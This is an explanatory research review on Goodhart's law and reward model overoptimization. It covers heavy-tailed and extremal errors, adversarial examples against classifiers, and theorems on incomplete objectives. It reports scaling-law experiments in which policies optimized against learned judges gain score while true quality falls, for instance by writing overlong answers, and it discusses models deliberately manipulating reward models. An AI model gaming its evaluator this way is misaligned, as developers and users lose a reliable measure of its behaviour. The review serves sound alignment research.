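$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{t^{p}\,\Pr(V>t)}{\Pr(X>t)} = 0 \quad \text{for some } p>1$$

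Under these conditions $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > t]$ returns to $\mathbb{E}[V]$ as $t$ grows, so the strongest selection does no better than picking a plan at random. They also prove a kind of converse. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. Gao and colleagues had already shown this for normal and bounded errors. Heavy tails help if they belong to the true value, because high scores then come almost entirely from real quality.

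To see how quickly the gain disappears, keep $V$ standard normal and give the error the density

$$f(x) = \frac{2}{\pi\,(1+x^2)^2}$$

This is a rescaled Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom. It has mean 0 and variance 1, like the normal error, but it exceeds 5 about once in 620 plans, compared with once in 3.5 million for the normal error.

| Choice rule | Normal error: score | Normal error: true value | Heavy-tailed error: score | Heavy-tailed error: true value |
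|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 0.66 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.25 | 1.26 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

With three plans, the heavy-tailed model is the better advisor. Searching a thousand plans with it yields no more gain than choosing among three, and searching a million yields almost none, although the winning plan scores 81.

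A small test could easily miss the difference. If the trustees gave 500 random plans their full month of study, there would be a 44% chance that the heavy-tailed model had overrated none of them by more than 5. The director would see a model that is usually close to the truth, and is close somewhat more often than the normal model.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of this problem in the reward models they measured. Kwa and Thomas still recommend that a developer who plans to generate many proposals and select by rating should have some reason to expect light-tailed errors. Otherwise, the developer should have a reason to think that training differs from selection, or that the link between error and true value works in the developer's favor.

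### How strongly can a chooser safely select?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines selection under several error distributions. In most of its cases, the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is small. When the error is exponential, stronger selection raises the expected true value up to a plateau. When the error is normal, it keeps rising. When the error follows a power law, with density falling like $x^{-3.5}$ in the plotted example, the expected true value first rises, then drops sharply and returns to the unselected average.

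The drop occurs because power-law errors above a threshold exceed it by an average amount that grows with the threshold. If the density falls like $x^{-4}$, for example, errors above a threshold average one and a half times the threshold. To score at least 10, a plan with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and such errors average 15. A plan with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and these average 13.5, for an average score of 14.5. So among the plans that pass, those with a true value of 0 have higher scores on average, and a chooser who keeps selecting by score will favor them.

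El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, drawn from the small-error cases, is to keep at least a share $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the options, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.9, the director could safely narrow the options to about the top half, and with 0.99, to the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, she would need a correlation of 0.99995, and no value model comes close to that on moral questions.

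The rule is probably too strict for most uses. It comes from a case where true values have a hard upper limit, so there is little left to gain once the chooser has found the good options. In the table's heavy-tailed example, the correlation is 0.71 and the rule would rule out any selection, yet best-of-100 gains about twice as much true value as best-of-3. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the true value a power-law tail too, lighter than the error's, the turn came only after selecting about the top one in 4 million. The director can't work out where the turn is from the correlation, because that depends on the tails.

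### Does this count as Goodhart's law?

The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional effect shouldn't be called a Goodhart effect. Its example is choosing basketball players by height. A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who may be much shorter, but is better on average than someone who is 6'3". Height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected by it, and it is no worse at the top of the range. The author would reserve "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error that an imperfect measure must cause. In a reply, Manheim points to the paper coauthored with Garrabrant, which more clearly connects the regressional effect to the observation that when two quantities are correlated, the most extreme cases on one are often not the most extreme on the other. That paper defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship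 between goal and proxy, and notes in a footnote that its categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

For normal errors, the objection is right about expected value, since each extra point of score adds the same $k$ to expected true value, however high the score. But the correlation between score and true value falls. When true value and error have equal variances, it is 0.71 over all plans and 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because plans with similar scores differ mostly in their errors. The post mentions this effect but sets it aside. For heavy-tailed errors, the objection fails because the relation between score and expected true value breaks down.

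Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the law benign in cases like the normal one, where the correlation among top scorers goes to zero but the true value still rises to its maximum. They call it weak when the expected true value stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong when it falls to the minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had called the law weak if further selection was useless and strong if it was harmful. Their power-law case, in which the true value falls back to the average, is therefore strong by their definition but weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's.

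The word "catastrophic" has caused a similar argument. A commenter on Kwa and Thomas's post objected that a return to the unselected average isn't very bad, since the chooser started there, and that an AI company might even find the theorem comforting. One of the post's authors replied that the word alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill completely while it learns another, and that if the base distribution is a language model before any alignment training, ending up no better than the base means the training achieved nothing. For the charity, an average plan is tolerable if the staff write the plans, but it could be disastrous if a program writes them at random.

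### Errors that depend on the true value

The guarantee that selection does no worse than chance relies on the assumption that error and true value are independent. For any fixed error $x$, a score above $t$ means that $V$ is above $t - x$, which can't lower the expected value of $V$. Averaging over all errors therefore can't lower it either.

Selection can do harm when the error is not independent of the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but worse options have heavier-tailed errors. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit. A table of average errors would not reveal the problem.

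Light tails don't guarantee success either. A counterexample in the comments on Kwa and Thomas's post starts with a standard normal true value and a normal error of variance 4, a combination in which stronger selection raises the expected true value without limit. It then removes the error for every plan whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The model is now more accurate, but excellent plans no longer have errors that could raise their scores. Very high scores therefore come almost only from mediocre plans with large errors, and the expected true value of a top scorer can't rise above 1.

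Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence more systematically. If true value and error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the expected true value above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

They require $a > b$, which keeps the factor positive. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the factor is −0.25, so higher scores mean worse plans. But then score and true value are negatively correlated over the whole base distribution, and any ordinary accuracy test would reveal the problem. Their other example lacks that warning. In it, the error follows a power law, and large errors tend to go with nearly worthless options. The true value of the top scorers falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is *lighter*, the reverse of what we would expect from the independent case. This is one constructed example, but it means that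 measuring the tail of the error isn't enough without knowing which options have the large errors.

Kwa and Thomas expect error and quality to be dependent in practice, because ambitious or heavily optimized plans vary more in quality and are also harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their post doubts that independent noise is a useful starting point. An expert can ordinarily judge a proposal for making AI safe fairly well, but the expert's errors on a proposal full of superhumanly clever manipulation would look nothing like random noise. One of the post's two authors agreed in the comments that extremal Goodhart is more important overall, and said they had left it out to show that bad outcomes are possible even when the errors are independent.

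## Extremal Goodhart: options unlike those the model learned from

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches options for which the usual relation between score and true value fails. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first separated the four mechanisms, illustrates this with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. Wadlow was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. A scout who relied on the usual link between height and basketball skill would have badly overestimated his ability.

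### A boundary that ordinary plans don't reveal

In Garrabrant's mathematical example, a score $U$ and a true value $V$ are normally distributed and positively correlated. He then keeps only the points inside a large circle, where $U^2 + V^2 < r^2$. The circle represents a limit on what is possible, which need not follow the correlation. Someone draws $n$ of the remaining points and selects the one with the highest $U$. While $n$ is small, increasing it raises both $U$ and $V$ on average. As $n$ grows to infinity, the selected point approaches the rightmost point of the circle, where $U = r$ and $V = 0$.

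For example, suppose both quantities have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and $r = 4$. The circle removes only about 0.3% of the points, so 500 random plans would have a correlation very close to 0.8 and show hardly any sign of a boundary. The table gives the winner's median score and the average true value at that score.

| Points drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
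|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

With few draws, the winner's true value is about 0.8 times its score, as the correlation predicts. The line with this slope meets the circle at a score of 3.1. Beyond that point, a higher score requires a lower true value, and the winner of a billion draws has a lower true value than the winner of ten. Without the circle, the winner of a billion draws would have a true value of nearly 5.

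Every point in the table comes from the same base distribution. The extreme points are rare enough that they can all be poor without affecting the correlation, so a test on random plans misses them. Light tails don't help here, because the boundary makes the error depend on the true value at the top.

### Simplified models and changed regimes

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two subtypes. In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the score simplifies it and fits only the region people have observed. Their example is a low-degree polynomial, which a modeler might choose because the higher-order terms are tiny in the data.

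Suppose every past plan for a district included at most 20 boreholes, and a plan with $x$ tens of boreholes has a true value of $x - x^3/100$, because each new borehole lowers the water table a little for the others. A value model that has learned $U = x$ overrates the past plans by at most 0.08. The true value peaks at about 58 boreholes. A plan with 100 boreholes scores 10 but has a true value of 0, and one with 200 scores 20 but has a true value of −60.

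In a regime change, the relationship itself changes past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above the speeds they can handle, which changes the link between measured wind and damage at those speeds. The charity would face a regime change if it supplied so much of the district that the government closed its own water service.

The remedies also differ. The cubic term has a small effect even in plans with 20 boreholes, so more precise data about ordinary plans could reveal it, but no amount of data about small plans would show how the government reacts to a very large one.

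### Why a search finds such options and an advisor seldom does

People who write spending plans mostly adapt earlier ones, so a value model trained on human verdicts on human proposals has seen many plans like those the staff will bring. A search for higher scores can lead to plans unlike any in the training data, since some of the highest scores lie where no training example corrected the model. A program that edits a plan step by step to raise its score can move further from the training data than best-of-$n$, because it can reach plans that the staff would not write in a billion attempts.

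A value model used as an advisor sometimes has to score an unfamiliar option, such as the first proposal to collect water from fog. The score may be badly wrong. But nobody picked the proposal for its score, so there is no particular reason to expect the error to favor it, and the staff can see that the proposal is unusual.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is an early demonstration with image classifiers. One recognized handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94% on ordinary test images. The researchers started from images of random pixels, changed some pixels at random, and kept a new image whenever the classifier assigned it to a digit with more confidence than it had any earlier image. Within 50 rounds, every run produced images that looked like static but that the classifier labeled as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

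A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence over the categories was only about 22%, although 45 categories reached 99%. A different generator, which draws regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, raised the median to 88% in 5,000 rounds. That is similar to the classifier's confidence about real photographs, but people couldn't recognize most of the images. (This classifier was much less accurate to begin with, with an error rate of 42.6% on ordinary photographs.)

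The same kind of generator had already produced recognizable images on Picbreeder, a website where visitors selected images they liked. Nguyen and colleagues showed some of these to the photograph classifier, and its first guess was often related to the name that the visitor had given the image. So the classifier gave sensible ratings to images that people had selected, and it was confidently wrong about images selected for its own high confidence. The Picbreeder examples are few and hand-picked, but the comparison is close to the one between using a value model as an advisor and using it as an optimization target.

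Their leading explanation is that such a classifier learns only where to draw the lines between categories. The region it assigns to "lion" may be far larger than the region that contains pictures of lions, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it resembles no training image. A value model likewise scores every possible text, but its training examples cover very few of them.

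Nguyen and colleagues tried averaging the confidence of three different networks, but some images still received at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories. They also added the fooling images to the training data as a separate category. This didn't help the digit classifier, even after 15 rounds of new fooling images and retraining, but it lowered the median confidence that the search could reach on the photograph classifier from 88% to 12%. They suspect that the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. If so, the repair worked because the classifier learned to spot one generator's style. Consistent with this, it labeled 64% of a set of recognizable Picbreeder images as computer patterns. A value model repaired in the same way might reject good plans along with bad ones because they looked machine-made.

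These classifiers are old and weak, and a modern language model has learned from a far wider range of material. The next section takes up the empirical question of whether the same thing happens to language-model judges.

### When the loss has no limit

Unlike an image of static, which is worthless but harmless, a plan that scores well can do great harm if it damages something the model ignores. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such damage has no limit.

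Suppose a list of attributes describes the world, and people prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The score depends on only some of the attributes, and an optimizer raises it as far as resources allow. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute that the score omits ends up at its minimum. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise the score.

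Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Because revenue and engagement are easier to measure, the designers score only those two. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it moves resources evenly toward the scored attributes, the total rises to 20, with 5 units of each of the four. If it continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, the total drops to 14.1.

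That loss is limited because the omitted attributes stop at zero. For a loss without limit, take two attributes: $a$ is the amount of water that the charity delivers and $b$ is the condition of the groundwater, both relative to some reference level. Let $a + b \le 0$ and

$$V = -e^{-a} - e^{-b}$$

Each attribute has diminishing returns and rapidly becomes more important as it runs short. Suppose the score counts only $a$, and the charity starts at $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, where the true value $V$ is −3.1. Delivering more water raises $V$ to −2 at $a = 0$, but $V$ then falls to −20 at $a = 3$ and −148 at $a = 5$. If the groundwater can always get worse, $V$ can fall without limit. If its condition can't fall below −3, $V$ levels off at about −20.

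Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the exact condition. For every level $u$, the set of possible states with $V \ge u$ must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. When this condition holds, optimizing any score that omits an attribute eventually takes $V$ below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When the condition fails, some incomplete score can be optimized in a way that keeps returning to states where $V$ is above a fixed level.

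The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Suppose instead that $V = a + b/2$, so people would always accept two units of damage to the groundwater for slightly more than one unit of delivered water. Then optimizing a score that counts only $a$ raises $V$ forever, however bad the groundwater gets. (Optimizing a score that counts only $b$ would still be ruinous.) Few people value delivered water and groundwater this way.

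A value model has no explicit list of attributes, but if none of the plans in its training data harmed the groundwater, it may never have learned to respond to that harm. It would then score plans as if groundwater did not matter. This does little damage when the model rates the staff's plans, because those plans leave the groundwater roughly as it was. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer must keep the omitted attributes fixed, and the score equals the true value at those fixed levels, every gain in the score is a gain in true value.

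They also study a person who updates the score as the world changes. Suppose the score counts the attributes people currently care about most, relative to the resources they require, and the optimizer wastes nothing. Then sufficiently small changes that raise the score also raise the true value, and the person can choose the attributes again before the optimizer goes further. If the optimizer can be wasteful, this is not guaranteed. It could destroy a large amount of groundwater for a tiny increase in the score, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

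Theorem 2 is about optimization that never stops, so it can't be used to predict when the true value starts to fall. In the groundwater example, the optimizer improved outcomes for a while, and a director who stopped it at the right moment would have been pleased with the result.

### How much information a safe target needs

The obvious response is to include more of what people care about in the score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much more would be enough if a very capable agent maximized that score. In their model, the agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy whose outcome has the highest expected score. The score depends only on the outcome. True values lie between −1 and 1.

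To say what counts as a catastrophe, they compare two kinds of ignorance:

- An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or about what people want. A humanoid robot whose movements come from an untrained neural network is an example. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The best average true value that such a policy can achieve is the contemporary value, $v_0$.
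- An uninformed reward contains no information either, but a capable agent now pursues it. If the robot were superintelligent and its reward came from an untrained network that turns camera images into numbers, it might rearrange the world to produce whatever images that network happened to favor. The best average true value from such a goal is the primordial value, $\bar v$, with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$.

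Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar v$ to be near zero and $v_0$ to be much higher. They place a safety threshold $v^\dagger$ somewhere between $\bar v + \bar\sigma/2$ and $v_0$, and call performance below it catastrophic. On this view, the danger comes from an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal, and ignorance alone is fairly safe.

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on $I(V;U)$, the mutual information between the true value and the score. This is measured in bits, and a designer who describes human preferences in a message of $k$ bits can't get more than $k$ bits into the score. If the agent's average true value is at least $v^\dagger$, then

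$$I(V;U) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(v^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar v + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $p$. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments that might be the real one. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest attainability of any outcome.

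Their toy case shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome is safe with probability $p_{\text{safe}}$, independently of the others, and attainable with probability $p_{\text{att}}$. Each policy leads to one outcome, and a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome.

Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, exactly one of which contains the attainable outcomes. The agent knows which group this is and picks its highest-scoring outcome, but the designer doesn't know which group it is. To make the agent safe 90% of the time, the designer needs a safe outcome at the top of about 90% of the groups. Facts about one group don't help with any other, so the designer must supply the information for each group separately. The KL factor is 8.5 bits per group, so the total is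 8.5 million bits.

That is only about a megabyte, which is tiny next to a language model with billions of parameters. The theorem becomes alarming only when attainable outcomes or safe outcomes are much rarer than this, and Marklund and colleagues argue that they are. Their example is a coding agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the full record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes. Since any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, the designer would need a contingency plan containing millions or billions of them.

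This estimate is probably too high. The KL factor depends on how many bits it takes to find some safe record, whereas specifying one particular record completely takes a terabyte. The two amounts are similar only if safety determines nearly every detail of the record. If half of all records were safe, one bit would be enough to find a safe one.

### If rewards are not independent

Theorem 1 also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, a designer who learns that one outcome is good learns nothing about another that differs from it by a single line in a log file. If moral verdicts worked like this, no value model could do better than chance on a case it hadn't seen, but the language models that matched most human verdicts on the ETHICS cases clearly did.

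Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Theorem 2 partly relaxes the assumption. They divide the outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true value, and the values of different cells are independent, so the designer can generalize perfectly within a cell but not at all beyond it. The bound keeps its form, but $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the highest chance that the agent can reach *some* outcome in a given cell.

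The factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ depends on whether the outcomes in a cell are attainable independently of each other. If a cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the factor falls from a million to 1.6. Marklund and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they expect similar outcomes to be attainable or unattainable together. If that holds exactly, and each policy leads to a single outcome, a cell is no easier to reach than any of its members and the factor stays at a million.

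The truth probably depends on how people would describe the cells. "Every village has clean water and little else has changed" covers an enormous number of detailed histories, which a charity could reach by boreholes, pipes or tanker trucks. The chance that a charity could attain such a cell seems far higher than one in a million. But the independence assumption may be fairly accurate for strange outcomes far from anything people have judged. The digit classifier generalized very well from one handwritten digit to another, but its confidence about static had no connection with what a person would say.

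The model also fixes the score in advance and assumes it contains no information about the environment beyond what human preferences reveal. A value model trained on real plans and their results contains plenty of such information. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the score as the agent acts, which would avoid the theorem's setting. They also prove that even a score with very few bits can do better than the contemporary value if the agent is sufficiently constrained.

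### What counts as catastrophic

Whether falling below the threshold in Theorem 1 is a catastrophe depends on what a capable agent would do with an arbitrary goal. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) now regard this kind of definition as problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment. They replace it with two other reference points.

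The baseline value, $v_\emptyset$, is the average true value if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, $v_\perp$, is the average true value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is a random sequence of states that is independent of human preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $v$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

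$$v \;\le\; \eta\, v_\perp + (1-\eta)\, v_\emptyset$$

A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, so it is $\eta$-catastrophic only for a tiny $\eta$. At $\eta = 1$, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary arrangement. In one example, the state moves around a 48-by-48 grid, and human activity gradually brings it closer to a square that people like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves a value of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

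Their other example is the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks. A uniformly random filling of the grid takes only 12 symbols of Python to describe and would almost never contain a building. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program that short could favor either good cities or cities the player would hate. The orthogonal value is therefore much worse than the baseline but much better than the worst case, which only a malicious agent would aim for. The argument depends on the programming language, and they admit that someone could contrive a language in which the best city has the shortest description.

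By this definition, a return to an average plan, which Kwa and Thomas called catastrophic, is not a catastrophe for the charity as long as its staff write the plans. The plan with 200 boreholes falls below the baseline, and how catastrophic it is depends on how much it would destroy of what the district has built up over the years.

### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone acts on the world, and it can occur even if everyone understands the relationships perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a builder who places windmills according to a model of wind speed and builds so many that they slow the wind. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the effect goes away if people only use scores to choose among existing options. An advisor that rates finished plans is therefore largely safe from it. The risk returns if the staff rewrite their plans to raise the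 ratings, or if every charity in a region follows the same advice and drills into the same aquifer.

Adversarial Goodhart is a much greater problem for an advisor, because somebody else can do the searching. If contractors have access to the value model, each can generate a thousand bids in private and submit the one with the highest score. The director chooses among only three bids, but each has already won a large search, so her choice could be as risky as picking the highest-scoring of 3,000 ordinary bids. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the measure secret, which may work against human contractors but is unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary.

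## Experiments that optimize against a learned judge

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true value of whatever the optimizer finds, and collecting human judgments on many thousands of responses is too expensive. Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and treated its scores as the true value. They used this gold reward model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Because the gold model can score any response at little expense, they could track the true value while they raised a smaller model's score.

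### The rise and fall of the true value

The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that answered written instructions. Each reward model learned from 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues then optimized against these models, using best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 60,000 and reinforcement learning with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With both methods, the true value rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

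Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and measure true value from the starting policy's average. These formulas fit the curves:

$$V_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad V_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the true value rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later.

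For best-of-$n$, the true value peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats (the best of about 150 responses), the gain would disappear at 16 nats (the best of about 24 million), and any stronger selection would do worse than picking a response at random. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the value falls more slowly, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

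Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying out different forms, so a good fit to the first data is weak evidence for them. But the best-of-$n$ formula, which they proposed after seeing runs with $n$ up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), also predicted the later results for $n$ up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

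Larger reward models gave a higher peak. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every reward model size, and only $\beta$ shrank as size increased. Training on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also found what they call weak evidence that reward models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons give about the same true value at best-of-1,000, whether that accuracy comes from size or data. The evidence is limited to a single family of models trained on labels from a single source. Still, it suggests that testing a value model as an advisor can sometimes predict how well it holds up under selection.

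### Which kind of Goodhart effect?

Independent normal errors alone would never make the true value fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that there was another cause. They read the linear term as regressional Goodhart, in which the score grows faster than $\alpha d$ and the difference in slope is the part of the gain that was only error. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to extremal Goodhart, and give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy then writes answers that are far too long. They had seen this in other experiments in the same setting.

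The smooth decrease of $\beta$ with reward model size fits this reading, since a larger model should handle unfamiliar responses better. But the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall, although Kwa and colleagues later measured light-tailed errors in other reward models, which makes that explanation less likely.

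Optimizing against an imperfect score doesn't have to make the true value rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere. It still ranks all options correctly, so no amount of selection on it does harm. The paper also summarizes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true value can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors.

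### Does a more capable policy do more damage?

Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy started from a higher true value and gained less from optimization. Its true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The gap between score and true value was also almost the same.

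The result is reassuring, but they tested only two sizes and say that a closer look might reveal trends they missed. They also advise caution in extrapolating their scaling laws to models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model (adversarial Goodhart), since none of theirs were. Many current models are far more capable than the ones they tested.

### How much selection the data can support

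Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but gave no clean rule for how much. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a theoretical model in which the true value of each possible response is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A chooser sees $M$ comparisons and then picks a response, departing from the base distribution by at most $K$ nats.

The amount of selection is one limit on the expected gain over a random pick. When $n$ is large, the best of $n$ normal draws beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and picking it takes roughly $\log n$ nats of selection. So $K$ nats can give a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and Aouad and colleagues prove that no rule can do better.

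The data set another limit. $M$ comparisons mention at most $2M$ different responses. Because the true values are independent, the data reveal nothing about any other response, whose expected true value is just the average. The most that the chooser can hope for is the best of the $2M$ responses in the data, a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. Together the limits give

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

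where $p$ is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. Ignoring constants, the gain grows like the square root of $\min(\log M, K)$.

The lower of the two limits caps the gain in true value. If $K$ is far below $\log M$, the developer could gain more by selecting harder. If it is far above, the extra selection can't add any true value and may select for the reward model's errors. So the selection budget should grow with $\log M$. For best-of-$n$, where $K$ is close to $\log n$, this means that $n$ can grow as a power of the number of comparisons. The best rule that Aouad and colleagues construct uses the data slightly less efficiently than the limit allows, which leaves the power somewhere between one half and one. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the charity could justify searching between 10 and 100 times as many plans.

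More data raises the limit only slowly, though. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by a factor of only about 1.4.

To test the law, they trained ten reward models with 0.6 billion parameters each on between 600 and 300,000 labels from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the $n$ at which best-of-$n$ gave the highest true value. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The square root of $\log M$ fit clearly better than $\log M$ only for the larger reward models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

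In another run they made the labels noisy by drawing each one at random, using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, instead of always marking the better response as preferred. Close pairs were often mislabeled, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels changed. The peaks still followed the same law, with fits of about 95–96%.

A value model trained on labels that are wrong a third of the time can still support a search, even though a model whose own verdicts were wrong that often would be a poor advisor. The reason is probably that the label errors favor no particular kind of response, so a model that learns from many comparisons can average them out. It can't average out a consistent bias, such as an annotator's preference for long answers.

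A developer can use the law to decide how fast to grow the budget, but not to choose its starting size. Aouad and colleagues found the best $n$ for each reward model by consulting the gold model, which nobody has in practice. They didn't train any policy. To approximate training with a KL penalty, they reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential of their scores, and the law held there too.

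### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods, including the widely used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the models' win rate stood in for the true value.

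The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose penalties, the models performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

Larger models overoptimized less, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the policy's size makes no difference. The likely explanation is that the policy's own probabilities define an implicit score here, so a larger policy is also a larger value model. Larger value models were also more robust to optimization in the earlier experiment.

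Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between this implicit score's accuracy at picking the preferred response and the quality of the summaries. So in this setting, the usual accuracy test for an advisor would not have helped a developer choose a model to optimize against.

### One judge as grader and as target

In more recent experiments, a language model often scores the responses, sometimes against a rubric. These experiments are especially useful when researchers measure the same judge both as an advisor and as an optimization target.

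Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, but picking the response it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. The judge picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

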